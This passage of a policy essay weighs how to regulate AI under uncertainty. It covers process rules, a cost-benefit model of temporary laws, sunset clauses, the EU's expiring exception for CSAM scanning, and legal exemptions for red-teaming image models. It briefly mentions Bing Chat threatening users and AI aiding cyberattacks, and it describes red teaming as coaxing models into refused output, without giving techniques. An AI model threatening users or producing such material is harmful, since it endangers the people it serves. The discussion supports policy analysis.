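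Part of their argument is that the existing evidence is lopsided. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the product but never published an account of what went wrong. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Developers can easily train a model not to insult an ethnic group, but subtler biases remain in the words it associates with different people. There is no data on harms that have never happened. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it, and engineers discounted the warnings partly because of those successes.

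The rest of the argument is that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies asked for more research to delay regulation. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) describe both cases in detail in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom commissioned after his veto. Studies linked smoking to lung cancer in the early 1950s, and tobacco companies' own research confirmed the danger. The companies still paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty, and one executive wrote that "doubt is our product". American cigarette packets carried no warning until 1966, and then only a single line saying that smoking "may be hazardous". In 1968 a report for the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps. In 1980 the institute published a booklet that played down those risks.

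The history of tobacco supports acting on good evidence and making companies disclose what they know, which is narrower than a case for early legislation. By 1964, when the US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer, the evidence was in and the companies were disputing it. Climate change is a better parallel because scientists predicted the damage before anyone could observe it, but they based their prediction on tested physics. Legislators who passed residence restrictions for sex offenders were also making a prediction, and Minnesota's review of past crimes did not support it.

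Casper and colleagues also object to who is asking for evidence. They report that five of the seventeen people who wrote a prominent 2024 call for evidence-based AI policy had company ties that the article did not disclose. Some of the five have since disclosed such ties. Readers should know about them, but an argument can be sound even when the person making it stands to gain. Legislators ignored the request for better evidence on sex-offender registries even though nobody was making money from it.

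*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tests part of the tobacco comparison, the idea that companies might gain control of regulators by swamping them with technical material, which scholars call information capture. It examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. After adjusting for comment length, it found that businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society organisations cited significantly more research and law. So the comments alone don't seem to be a route to information capture. This is only weak evidence that AI companies behave differently from tobacco companies, because a company that wants delay can say that too little is known without citing anything, and the study did not cover private lobbying or the research that companies pay for.

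### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with an AI system, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a required nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that poor understanding can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because process rules usually cost little and supply the missing information.

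They list 15 goals of this kind. Governments would set up institutes to study AI risks. Developers would register their most advanced models, including any they never release, and report how much computing power they use. They would assess the risks themselves, have outsiders assess them too, monitor each model after release and report serious incidents. The law would protect employees who report violations.

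Lawyers warn engineers against recording dangers in emails, because the emails may surface in a lawsuit. A company that investigates its own product can therefore end up worse off than one that never looked. Casper and colleagues propose requiring every developer to keep records and letting courts compare a defendant's records with those of its competitors. Sparse records would then count against a company, so companies would benefit from documenting carefully.

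By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 measures by February 2025. Britain and the United States had each adopted one, the creation of a government institute. No country they reviewed let courts compare records. A year later, Bengio and colleagues reported that China, the European Union and the United States had begun to introduce safety evaluations, disclosure rules and incident reporting, but too recently for anyone to know how useful they were.

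The two sides of this dispute agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. Casper and colleagues criticise a 2024 article on which Bommasani was first author. Yet Bommasani and colleagues recommend public disclosure, outside evaluation, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harm, and they cite Casper's paper in support. They also reject the idea that only observed harm counts as evidence, since people can know what a nuclear weapon would do without seeing one explode. The two sides still disagree about how much proof a government needs before it restricts a model.

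Thresholds are a good example of a rule that officials can correct, which Collingridge would probably have approved of. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Developers have since found ways to improve a model by using more computing power when it answers, which the threshold does not count. Casper and colleagues defend such thresholds for process rules, because a badly set threshold means that some company does unnecessary paperwork. The Act also lets regulators use other measures, and a scientific panel can alert them to a risky model that falls below the threshold.

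### The critics' case

Milton Mueller reviewed the draft of the California report in March 2025 for the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech. He mainly criticizes "anticipatory governance", the attempt to prevent a technology's harms by regulating it early. He argues that this assumes knowledge nobody has, because the effects of a transformative technology appear only as people use it. In his view, governments can look ahead three or four years at most and otherwise have to deal with problems as they arise.

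The draft had used the internet as a warning, claiming that policymakers missed an early chance to make it secure. Mueller calls this bad history. The draft's evidence of early warnings was a 1976 article, written several years before engineers settled the internet's basic protocol and well before the public could use it. Regulators in 1976 would have been guessing about a network that did not exist. Mueller thinks they would also have done damage, because telephone companies would have used the rules to protect their revenue and governments to control information.

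Mueller is right about the dates. The final report still says that researchers had identified the weaknesses "decades" before the Morris worm, a program that spread through 5 to 10 percent of all connected machines in a day in 1988, but the 1976 article came only twelve years earlier. His argument is weaker for the period after the worm, when everyone could see the problem and the internet was not yet a mass commercial network. Lawmakers could have adopted security rules in 1989 without foreseeing the smartphone, though nobody knows whether those rules would have worked.

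Mueller also argues that rules should apply to uses of AI, such as flight control, rather than to models in general, because the familiar harms are old problems that AI makes slightly easier to cause. He wrote that there was no evidence that advanced models had transformed any of them. Newer evidence weakens that claim. Bengio and colleagues describe growing evidence that AI is used in real cyberattacks, and several companies added safeguards to their 2025 models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A rule on flight software would not address either problem. His advice works better where a harmful use is easy to identify and somebody already regulates it.

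He agrees with the people he criticises on some points. He welcomes the draft's advice to concentrate on marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what older technology already allows, and he supports legal protection for independent researchers who test models. So even a strong opponent of early regulation can accept a rule meant to gather evidence.

Other commenters on the California draft objected to its choice of cases. Some thought AI companies had been far more open than tobacco companies, since many publish safety reports. Others said the cases showed policy successes, not failures. The second complaint is serious. In the final report's three main cases, governments acted too late, and in its three shorter ones (pesticides, building codes and seat belts), regulation worked. None of the six is an early rule that turned out badly and stayed in force, so a reader learns only about the harm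 done by waiting. California's own residence restriction, which the state's highest court cut back in 2015, could have served as a counterexample.

### What the sex-offender and drug laws add

The older laws seem at first to support the critics. Legislators acted before they had evidence, the rules spread, and later studies rarely changed them. Controls on fentanyl-related substances followed the same pattern, even though the first order was temporary. Bengio and colleagues warn about this kind of entrenchment.

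However, legislators designed neither set of laws to produce evidence, and Schedule I makes evidence harder to get, so these laws are a poor test of what Casper and colleagues propose. Residence restrictions and Schedule I would count as substantive rules under their distinction, and they agree that a legislature can sometimes postpone such rules for lack of knowledge.

Developers may fear that reporting duties will lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues reply that if heavier rules follow, it will be because the new information persuaded people that they were needed. The history of sex-offender registration casts some doubt on this reply. Registration began as something close to a process rule, a duty to give police an address. Legislators then published the addresses and restricted where registrants could live, without waiting for evidence from the registers that either step was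 necessary. Once a government has a list of people or companies, it can easily attach new duties to everyone on it. AI developers have more political power to resist new duties than registrants had, but that power has little to do with whether the evidence supports those duties.

A rule that generates evidence helps only if somebody then has to act on it. The registers eventually produced good data, including the Michigan records that Hanson and colleagues used to estimate risk. But legislators did not have to respond to the data, and Oregon's instead limited what officials could consider.

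### A worked model

A simple calculation shows how much that last condition matters. Suppose a rule costs 4 units a year and, if it works, prevents harm worth 10 units a year. Legislators give it a 40 percent chance of working. A study will settle the question in three years, and they are counting costs and benefits over the next 20 years.

A permanent rule has an expected benefit of 4 a year (40 percent of 10) and costs 4 a year. Its expected net value over the whole period is therefore 0, so on these figures legislators have no reason to prefer passing it to not passing it.

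Now suppose the rule expires after three years unless they renew it. The first three years are again worth 0. If the study shows that the rule works, they renew it and gain 6 a year for 17 years, or 102. If it shows that the rule fails, they let it lapse and lose nothing more. The expected value is 40 percent of 102, which is 40.8.

That assumes the legislators follow the study. Let *r* be the chance that they do, and suppose that otherwise they renew the rule whatever the study finds, as legislatures often do. The temporary rule is then worth 40.8 × *r*, or 20.4 if *r* is one half. If *r* is zero, the rule is in effect permanent, except that legislators have to keep voting to renew it.

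If the legislators start out more confident, at 60 percent, the permanent rule is worth 2 a year, or 40 in total. The temporary rule is worth 40 + 27.2*r*. The 27.2 is the 40 percent chance that the rule fails, multiplied by the 68 they save by not keeping a useless rule for 17 years.

Legislators could also wait three years and pass the rule only if the study supports it. At 60 percent, this option is worth 61.2, provided researchers can get the evidence without the rule and legislators then act on it.

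| Choice | Value at a 40% chance | Value at a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent rule | 0 | 40 |
| Temporary rule | 40.8*r* | 40 + 27.2*r* |
| Temporary rule that blocks the research | 0 | 40 |
| Waiting, if evidence is available without the rule | 40.8 | 61.2 |

If the rule prevents the study, as drug scheduling sometimes may, making it temporary has no advantage. At 60 percent, waiting is also better than the temporary rule unless *r* is above about 0.78. So the case for acting early is strongest where people can learn little without the rule. With residence restrictions, people could learn without the rule, because Minnesota's officials found their answer in old case files.

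The model can also be applied to the process rules that Casper and colleagues want. Suppose a reporting duty reduces the total value by 1 a year for three years and yields the same evidence. At 60 percent, waiting with that duty in force is worth 58.2, still well above the 40 from a permanent ban. The duty would be worth having even if the reduction were several times larger, as long as the evidence settled the question. Three years may not be enough to settle it for a rare crime, as the evaluation of residence restrictions in Michigan and Missouri showed.

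The model omits three things that could change the ranking. One is irreversible harm. The model treats harm during the wait as an ordinary yearly loss, but nobody can recall an abuse image or a method for making a weapon once people have copied it. If the rule had a 60 percent chance of working, and waiting also allowed a lasting loss of 40 that a working rule would have prevented, the value of waiting would fall by 24, to 37.2, and the permanent rule would be the better choice. Irreversibility can also count against acting, since a person imprisoned under a useless law does not get the years back.

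Temporary laws also create legal uncertainty. Companies may put off buying safety equipment that they might not need in three years, and police may hesitate to train officers to enforce an offence that is about to expire.

The last is that a good rule might lapse by mistake, through a crowded timetable or a misleading study. At a 60 percent chance of success, legislators would lose 61.2 if every working rule were certain to lapse, more than twice the 27.2 they gain by reliably ending the failures. This risk matters most for a taboo harm. Suppose legislators value the harm at 100 a year instead of 10, because it is the abuse of children. Even at a 40 percent chance of success, losing a working rule is then 16 times as bad for them as keeping a useless one, so a permanent law looks prudent as long as a useless law does nothing worse than waste money. If it causes more of the same harm, as public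 notification may do, keeping it is no longer the cautious option.

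## What happens when laws are given an expiry date

A temporary law is better than a permanent one only if legislators act on what they learn before it expires. American states, Congress and the European Union have all passed laws with an end date, with mixed results.

### Sunset clauses, review clauses and experiments

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it, so the law's supporters have to win a vote to keep it. A review clause requires someone to assess the law by a set date, but the law stays in force whatever the assessment finds. Its opponents have to win a vote to end it, as they would with any other statute.

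In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the legal scholar Jacob Gersen argues for sunset clauses, which he thinks suit new and poorly understood risks because a legislature can act at once and decide again when it knows more. Opponents give up less when a law is temporary, so it is easier to pass, but its supporters have to win again to keep it. A sunset clause can therefore help a bad law pass if doubters vote for it expecting it to expire, and later legislators then renew it out of habit.

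The legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás distinguishes sunset clauses from experimental laws in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014). An experimental law applies for a limited time to only some people or places. Evaluators compare those people or places with the rest, and legislators then decide whether to extend the law to the whole country. A plain sunset clause sets a date for deciding whether to renew a law but provides no comparison group.

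The main legal objection to experiments is that they treat similar people differently. Ranchordás thinks governments can justify this if the difference is temporary and they carry out a proper evaluation. The objection is stronger in criminal law, where the same act could mean prison in one county and no punishment in the next. But legislators already draw arbitrary lines without planning to study the effects. For example, North Carolina's cut-off date for longer registration became an experiment only because a researcher noticed it.

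### The American record

Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, which closes state agencies unless legislators renew them after a review. About 35 other states copied the idea within a few years. Closures were rare, reviews were expensive, and by 1990 about a dozen states had repealed or suspended their laws.

Texas runs the best-known surviving programme. A commission with its own staff reviews most agencies about once every 12 years. By the commission's count, legislators have abolished roughly 40 agencies since 1977 and merged or transferred about 50 more. Most agencies survive, usually with amendments, and legislators adopt most of the commission's recommendations, so the reviews influence the law mainly by reforming agencies.

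The deadlines have also caused trouble. In 2017 the state's lieutenant governor held back a bill that would have kept the Texas Medical Board open, to force a special session on other subjects, including which bathrooms transgender people could use. Two years later, legislators failed to agree on a bill to renew the plumbing board, although hardly anyone wanted Texas to stop licensing plumbers. The governor used his disaster powers to keep the board open by executive order.

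The USA Patriot Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, set 16 surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent in March 2006. It kept renewing the other two, which covered demands for business records and wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone.

Those renewals didn't test whether the business-records power worked, because few legislators knew how officials were using it. The government had secretly interpreted it as permission to collect records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. The public learned this only when Edward Snowden leaked documents in June 2013. In January 2014, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported that it could not identify any case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete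 difference to a counterterrorism investigation.

The power lapsed on 1 June 2015, and Congress restored it a day later in a law that ended bulk collection. The end date mattered because supporters of bulk collection could have protected a permanent power just by blocking the reform bill, whereas blocking it now would have meant losing the power altogether.

The federal ban on assault weapons is the best-known American law to expire on a set date. From September 1994 it prohibited the manufacture and sale of certain semi-automatic guns with military features, and of new magazines holding more than ten rounds. In 2004 the criminologist Christopher Koper and colleagues evaluated the ban for the Justice Department. They found that the banned guns' share of gun crime had fallen by 17 to 72 percent in the places they studied. But these guns were used in at most about 8 percent of gun crimes before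 the ban, and older large magazines were still plentiful and legal. Koper expected renewing the ban to have a small effect on gun violence at best, perhaps too small to measure reliably.

That was weak evidence either way, but weaker against the ban, because the stock of old magazines would have shrunk with time. The evaluation did not determine whether the ban was renewed. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to attach a ten-year renewal to a bill protecting gun companies from lawsuits, then voted down the whole bill. House leaders never scheduled a vote on renewal. The ban lapsed that September, though neither chamber had voted to end it.

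Review clauses have had less visible effect. In 2018 Congress passed a law known as FOSTA, which made it a crime to run a website with the intent to promote prostitution, with heavier penalties where sex trafficking is involved. Congress also told the Government Accountability Office to report on how victims were using the law to recover money. The auditors found in 2021 that prosecutors had brought one case under the new offence and that no court had awarded a victim damages under it. Congress did not change the law in response. The report covered only three years and could not show whether FOSTA reduced trafficking. It gave legislators a reason to look into that question, but they were not required to do so.

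### A temporary exception to European privacy law

The EU has put a real expiry date on a law about child sexual abuse. Its ePrivacy Directive forbids companies to monitor the content of communications without users' consent. In December 2020, a change in definitions extended that rule to webmail and messaging apps, which several companies had been scanning for child sexual abuse material for years. Facebook stopped scanning European messages. According to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* (2026), reports concerning the EU fell by about 58 percent before the temporary law allowed scanning again.

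The EU passed that law in July 2021 as a derogation, meaning an exception to another law. It let companies scan messages voluntarily for three years while the EU negotiated permanent rules. The EU had still not agreed on them when the three years were nearly over, so in April 2024 it extended the exception to 3 April 2026.

Companies scan in two main ways. Hash-matching looks for the digital fingerprints of known CSAM. Classifiers are AI tools that estimate whether an image shows abuse or whether a conversation looks like grooming, an adult's attempt to win a child's trust for sexual purposes. Classifiers can find new material, including images made with AI, but they make more mistakes than hash-matching.

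### What the Commission's reports could show

The exception had a review clause as well as an end date, and it required more evidence than most laws on taboo harms do. Companies had to publish figures every year. Member states had to count the reports they received, the children they identified and the people they convicted. The European Commission then had to assess whether the law was proportionate.

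Little of the required data arrived. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2023) describes member states that missed the deadline or supplied nothing. Some police databases did not record what had started a case, so officials could not tell which children they had found through company scanning. The number of reports NCMEC listed as sent to a country often differed from the number the country listed as received.

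Two years later, the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) described much the same problems. The Commission had not adopted a standard form for companies until November 2024, forty months after the law passed. The companies did not use it for that year's figures, arguing that it had come too late. Their figures for the EU were:

| Company | Found in 2023 | Found in 2024 | Error rate, 2023 → 2024 |
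|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 3.6 million files | 1.5 million files | 0.32% → 0.12% |
| Microsoft | 9,000 files | 5,800 files | No figure |
| Google | 1,558 files | 1,824 files | 1.14% → 0.54% |
| LinkedIn | 2 files | 1 file | 0% → 0% |
| Yubo, a social app | 7,720 accounts | 4,484 cases | 20% → 13% |

The error rates are not comparable. Google divided the number of files its human reviewers rejected by the number its software had flagged. Meta counted only files it restored after a user complained, so its rate leaves out mistakes that nobody appealed. Yubo's figures cover grooming and new images, where software makes mistakes more often.

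The totals are no better as a measure of protection, because they don't show whether more or fewer children were abused. The number of files Meta found fell from 6.6 million in 2022 to 1.5 million in 2024, although the law allowed scanning throughout. This may be partly because Meta began encrypting Messenger conversations by default in late 2023. Over the same two years, grooming reports to NCMEC concerning the EU rose from about 7,700 to 106,000.

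In both reports, the Commission concludes that the data cannot settle whether the law was proportionate, but then finds "no indications that the derogation is not proportionate". In the 2023 report, it adds that the law appears to be effective. The Commission is treating missing evidence as mildly reassuring. Critics make the opposite mistake when they read an inconclusive registry study as proof of failure. The reports show that police identified thousands of children in each period, but not how many they would have missed without scanning.

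The European Commission also says it would not "be appropriate to apply a numerical standard" to the number of children rescued. This is nearly a textbook example of refusing a taboo trade-off. The refusal is reasonable if the alternative is deciding how many scanned messages one child is worth. But counting the children found through each method doesn't require that decision, and it would help people protect children by showing whether hash-matching or grooming detection finds more of them.

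### The votes of 2026

In December 2025, three weeks after its second report, the Commission proposed extending the exception to April 2028. The European Parliament wanted a shorter and narrower version. Under the terms in its *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026), companies could scan for known material, but could look for new images or grooming only after a specific report. They could not scan end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read.

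Scanning for new abuse material is likely to flag far more innocent items than scanning for known material. Microsoft scanned 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified about 26,000 as CSAM. The Commission cites an estimate that the leading hash-matching tool, which detects known material, wrongly flags at most one item in 50 billion, so a scan of that size would probably produce no false matches. It also cites a classifier for new material with a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, which would wrongly flag about 9.6 million of the same items. Companies can reduce that number by making the classifier stricter or scanning fewer messages, but then they miss more abuse.

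The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, wanted to keep the old scope, and talks broke down on 16 March. Parliament rejected the extension on 26 March (European Parliament, *Child sexual abuse online*, 2026), and the exception expired after 3 April.

The March vote had ended Parliament's first reading of the bill, but the legislative procedure remained open. In June, Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, urged the governments to try again. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission to the European Parliament* (2026) attributes this appeal to Parliament, although Parliament's latest vote had gone against the bill. Because the expired law could not be extended, the Council adopted a new one with the same rules on 2 July and sent it to Parliament for a second reading.

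At first reading, a simple majority of the votes cast decides, but at second reading the Council's text stands unless an absolute majority of all members, then 360, votes to reject or amend it. Not voting at second reading therefore has the same effect as voting for the text. EDRi's *The "Chat Control 1.0" saga* (2026), an account by a network of European digital rights groups, reports that 112 members did not vote.

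| Date | Question | For | Against | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March | Extend to August 2027 with a narrower scope | 458 | 103 | Passed, but talks with the Council failed |
| 26 March | Extend the exception | 228 | 311 | Failed, and the law expired |
| 9 July | Reject the Council's new law | 314 | 276 | Failed, 46 votes short of 360 |
| 9 July | Allow scanning of specific suspects only | 322 | 255 | Failed, 38 short |
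| 9 July | Forbid scanning for unknown CSAM | 345 | 237 | Failed, 15 short |
| 9 July | Forbid scanning for grooming | 346 | 254 | Failed, 14 short |

Although 311 votes were enough to end the law in March, 314 votes in July were not enough to stop it from coming back. Parliament passed amendments excluding end-to-end encrypted messages, and the Council accepted them. The new exception took effect on 31 July 2026 and runs until 3 April 2028.

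### What happened to reports during the gap

The lapse lasted almost four months, about as long as the period after December 2020 in which reports fell by 58 percent. Europol, the EU's police agency, and Germany's federal police warned of serious damage to investigations. If companies had stopped scanning, the lapse would have been a rough natural experiment.

Most of the large companies continued, and Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap announced that they would do so on other legal grounds. In late June, Meister (2026) published figures from the German police in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*. The police were still receiving more than 10,000 reports a month, slightly fewer than before, and said they could not yet establish a concrete link between the decline and the end of the law. Monthly totals had always varied a good deal.

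The most likely reason the two gaps differed is that Meta stopped scanning in 2020 but continued in 2026. Meta supplied more than 99 percent of the files in the companies' 2023 and 2024 figures. Meister concludes that the law was unnecessary. But the figures behind that conclusion cover one country and less than three months, and companies may have kept scanning because they expected a new law soon. A longer gap or a lawsuit might have led them to stop.

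Companies that kept scanning after the law expired were taking a legal risk. Child-protection groups disagreed about how large it was. NCMEC wrote that platforms were "no longer able" to scan voluntarily, while the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds CSAM and gets it removed, said that EU law did not explicitly prohibit voluntary scanning. The preamble to the new law, *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), takes the stricter view that general data protection law is not a sufficient basis for scanning. The new exception is not retroactive, so it does not cover scanning done in the gap.

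Meister also reports that only slightly more than half of the reports reaching the German police concern anything criminal. This is compatible with error rates below 1 percent, because a file that software correctly matches to a database may still be legal in Germany. American and European definitions differ. The German figure is more relevant to someone whose private photograph ends up with the police.

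### Two accounts of the same year

Child-protection groups think this law should never have had an expiry date. IWF's *EU Failure on Child Safety* (2026) argues that a fall in reports means police find fewer victims, not that fewer children suffer. It adds that a law limited to known material would miss newly generated AI images, a growing share of the problem. The IWF wants a permanent law before April 2028.

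Its point that fewer reports don't mean less abuse is right, but it also limits what the 58 percent figure can prove, because more reports don't necessarily mean more rescues. The member states did not supply the number needed to measure rescues, which is how many children police found because of a scan.

EDRi describes the episode as one of mass surveillance and procedural tricks. It objects that supporters used an urgent procedure to skip the committee stage and hold the vote in the last session before the summer break, when many members are away. The timing probably helped them, but nobody knows how the 112 missing members would have voted, and the 360-vote rule comes from the EU treaties and applies to every law at second reading.

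The two groups also define mass surveillance differently, though both describe the scanning accurately. The IWF says scanning is not mass surveillance, because no human sees a message unless software flags it. EDRi calls it mass surveillance because the software examines everyone's messages, including those of people nobody suspects.

The episode counts against a simple theory of taboo, since 311 elected politicians voted to let a child-protection law expire. They could do so because they were weighing it against privacy, which people also treat as a sacred right, rather than against money. Their choice was more like the hospital administrator's choice between two children than his choice between a child and a budget. Registrants and people convicted over synthetic images rarely have such an argument, or at least not one that voters share.

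Freshfields' *An Uncertain Path Forward* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the Council's version of the long-term law would make the exception for voluntary scanning permanent. A review clause in that version would also require the Commission to assess within three years whether to make scanning compulsory, but would not require it to consider ending the law.

### Reviews and end dates in AI law

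Most of the prominent AI laws have review duties and no general end date. Utah is the exception.

| Law | End date | Review duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | None | Yearly check of the banned practices and the high-risk list; full evaluation by August 2029 and every four years after |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | None | Yearly advice on updating its definitions; yearly summaries of safety incidents |
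| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | None | Yearly reports from a new state office |
| Utah's AI Policy Act (2024) | May 2025, later moved to July 2027 | A state office studies AI and advises legislators |

The AI Act's reviews are the most thorough, but postponing the high-risk duties has weakened the first full evaluation. When it takes place in August 2029, those duties will have applied for at most 20 months, and for only a year to AI inside products. The yearly check of banned practices should cover the new ban on AI systems that make CSAM, which is more review than section 1466A, the American obscenity statute, has ever had.

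SB 53 makes developers of the most advanced models publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. Both laws mostly regulate process, and they will produce information about incidents that nobody collected before. SB 53 also provides for yearly advice on whether its definitions still cover the right models and developers, but neither law requires anyone to find out whether published plans make accidents less likely. Finding out would be difficult with so few developers and no comparison group.

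Utah's law required businesses, in some situations, to tell people they were dealing with AI. It also set up an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can sign agreements that relax particular rules for a company for up to a year, with one possible extension. The company must follow agreed safeguards and share what it learns. One agreement lets the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for common drugs, with doctors reviewing the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine.

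When the first end date approached in 2025, legislators postponed it and narrowed the disclosure duty, which had applied too broadly. After the office studied mental-health chatbots, legislators passed a separate law on them. This is roughly what Gersen hopes a sunset will do, although legislators, officials and companies in this state largely agreed with each other.

Matt Perault and Scott Babwah Brennen, who study technology policy, want governments to go further and run policy experiments. A government would try a rule for a fixed period, require the companies involved to share data, and use the results to decide whether to keep the rule. Programmes like Utah's usually test relaxing a rule, but an experiment can equally test a new obligation. Perault later became head of AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies and generally wants lighter regulation, so it is worth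 checking that any such programme tests both kinds of change.

Utah's agreements are also not experiments in Ranchordás's sense, because the companies volunteer, and presumably the careful ones volunteer first. A trial of AI prescribing would be much more informative if a lottery chose which clinics started six months before the others.

### Designing the end date

An expiry date has to leave enough time to evaluate the law. Ten years was too short for the assault weapons ban because Congress had exempted millions of existing magazines. Very short periods are worse because they lead to hurried extensions, as with the Patriot Act and the temporary order on fentanyl-related substances, and each extension makes the next seem routine. For a rare crime, legislators should calculate how many cases an evaluation needs and set the date accordingly.

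Evidence collection has to begin on the day a law takes effect, using existing forms. The European exception needed one extra field in each police database, recording whether a company's scan had started the case. Adding that field in 2021 would have cost little, and by 2026 both sides could have argued about a count of those cases. Staggering the start across countries would have been better still, since those that began later could have served as a comparison.

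Whoever reviews a law should not be its author. The Commission drafted the exception, assessed it and proposed its extension, and it gave the law the benefit of the doubt in each of its reports. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board was much blunter about the phone records programme. But an independent reviewer also needs access, and the board published its findings only after a leak had made the programme public.

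Lawmakers can let some parts of a law expire and keep others. Parliament's version of March 2026 would have kept hash-matching and dropped most of the scanning for new material, which was sensible because the two methods have very different error rates. The same approach suits criminal law. Few people would want the offence of distributing abuse images to lapse because legislators had no time to renew it, but Congress could keep the offence permanent and let the ENFORCE Act's registration duty expire after ten years.

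The effect of an expiry date also depends on the vote required for renewal, as the European Parliament discovered. If absent members count as supporters, a law with an expiry date becomes something like a permanent law. No clause can fully prevent a temporary law from becoming permanent, because legislators can always repeal the end date, as Washington's did with their residence restriction.

Critics often object that sunsets favour well-funded opponents, who can outspend a law's supporters each time it comes up for renewal. Rebecca Kysar, a tax scholar, adds that expiring tax breaks give politicians regular chances to collect donations from the businesses that want them renewed. The assault weapons ban fits the objection, since gun-rights groups only needed House leaders to do nothing. In the European case, however, Google, Meta and Microsoft wanted the exception renewed and lost the March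 vote to a coalition in which privacy campaigners were prominent.

The objection is strongest for laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which apply to some of the richest companies in the world. An end date would give those companies a chance to get rid of the law by delaying its renewal, so a review clause with independent auditors is probably safer for these laws. Criminal laws on taboo harms have the opposite problem, since hardly anyone lobbies against them. If registration for synthetic images had an end date, a rich opponent would be unlikely to use it to end the law. Legislators would be much more likely to vote unanimously to delete the end date, as they did in Washington.

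## Exemptions that let researchers test AI models lawfully

An expiry date on a law achieves little if nobody can lawfully gather the evidence for deciding whether to renew it. Some of the most useful research on AI-generated abuse images is a crime. Developers look for a model's dangerous abilities by red teaming, which means trying to make the model produce what it should refuse. A tester who gets an image model to produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM) has created illegal material.

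A research exemption is a defence or licence for study that would otherwise be an offence. Britain passed a law in 2026 that allows one for testing AI models, but the United States has not.

### Why the test can be a crime

US federal law bans knowingly making, distributing or possessing CSAM, and the National Association of Attorneys General points out that it has no exception for research or testing. Someone who possesses fewer than three images has a defence if they promptly destroy them or report them to the police, but that defence does not cover production.

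Fully synthetic images come under the obscenity statute instead, but this doesn't help testers much because courts have protected only possession at home, and companies test models on their own servers. Testers also can't be sure in advance that the output won't look like a real child.

The ENFORCE Act would require an engineer convicted over an obscene test image to register as a sex offender. No prosecutor seems to have charged a company's safety tester so far, and a jury might well sympathise with one. But penalties this severe can deter people from testing even when a charge is unlikely.

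### How companies have responded

Stanford researchers Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Liu interviewed 52 people between mid-2024 and early 2025, including platform staff, police officers and victims. They found that legal risk is hindering red teaming at mainstream AI developers, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. Stanford HAI's *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* acknowledges that they could not get interviews with firms that sell red-teaming services. Those firms may know the most about which tests clients avoid. The finding is credible, but nobody has counted the tests that companies have skipped, just as nobody has counted the studies of Schedule I drugs that were not done.

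In *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025), an engineer at Thorn, a nonprofit that builds child-protection technology, says that when one of Thorn's own models performs badly, its engineers have to wait for feedback from partners who can lawfully store and review CSAM. He says Thorn would do more red teaming if it knew which parts of that testing were legally risky.

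Some companies test their models despite the legal risk. Meta, Microsoft and the model-sharing site CivitAI committed in 2024 to principles from Thorn that include red teaming for AI-generated CSAM. Anthropic says its own experts test for material that sexually exploits children. Few companies describe their testing, possibly for fear of prosecution, so outsiders can't tell how thorough it is. An industry guide, the Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI*, advises testers to imitate real offenders while staying within the law, but testers often can't do both when the test involves images.

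### Four kinds of exemption

| Form | Whom it protects | How long it lasts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act of Congress | Anyone who meets its conditions | Until Congress repeals it | Congress has not passed one |
| State exemption, as in Arkansas | Testers charged under that state's law | Until the state repeals it | Federal prosecutors can still bring charges |
| Justice Department policy, like the one of 2022 on hacking | People whom federal prosecutors believe acted in good faith | Until an administration withdraws it | Does not bind state prosecutors or people who sue |
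| Licensed testers, as Britain plans | Organisations that ministers approve | As long as the licence does | Ministers decide who may test |

Arkansas wrote an exception for adversarial testing into its law on possessing CSAM. The exception is useful mainly as a template for other legislatures, since a tester in Arkansas still has to obey federal law.

American reformers most often cite a 2022 Justice Department policy as their model. Security researchers look for flaws by breaking into systems, and for years they risked charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law. In May 2022 the department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under that act. To qualify, it is not enough to claim to be a researcher; the work must be designed to avoid harm, and the results must be used mainly to make systems safer.

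The department could issue a similar policy on CSAM testing without waiting for Congress, but testers would have more reason to distrust it. Prosecutors usually have five years to bring a hacking charge, whereas federal CSAM offences have no time limit. A later administration could withdraw the policy and charge someone for a test done years earlier. A court might refuse to convict someone who relied on an official promise, but few company lawyers would want to depend on that. Executive orders are just as easy to withdraw. Within days of taking office, President Trump revoked President Biden's orders on AI, including one that had led to a government report calling for more research on this kind of testing.

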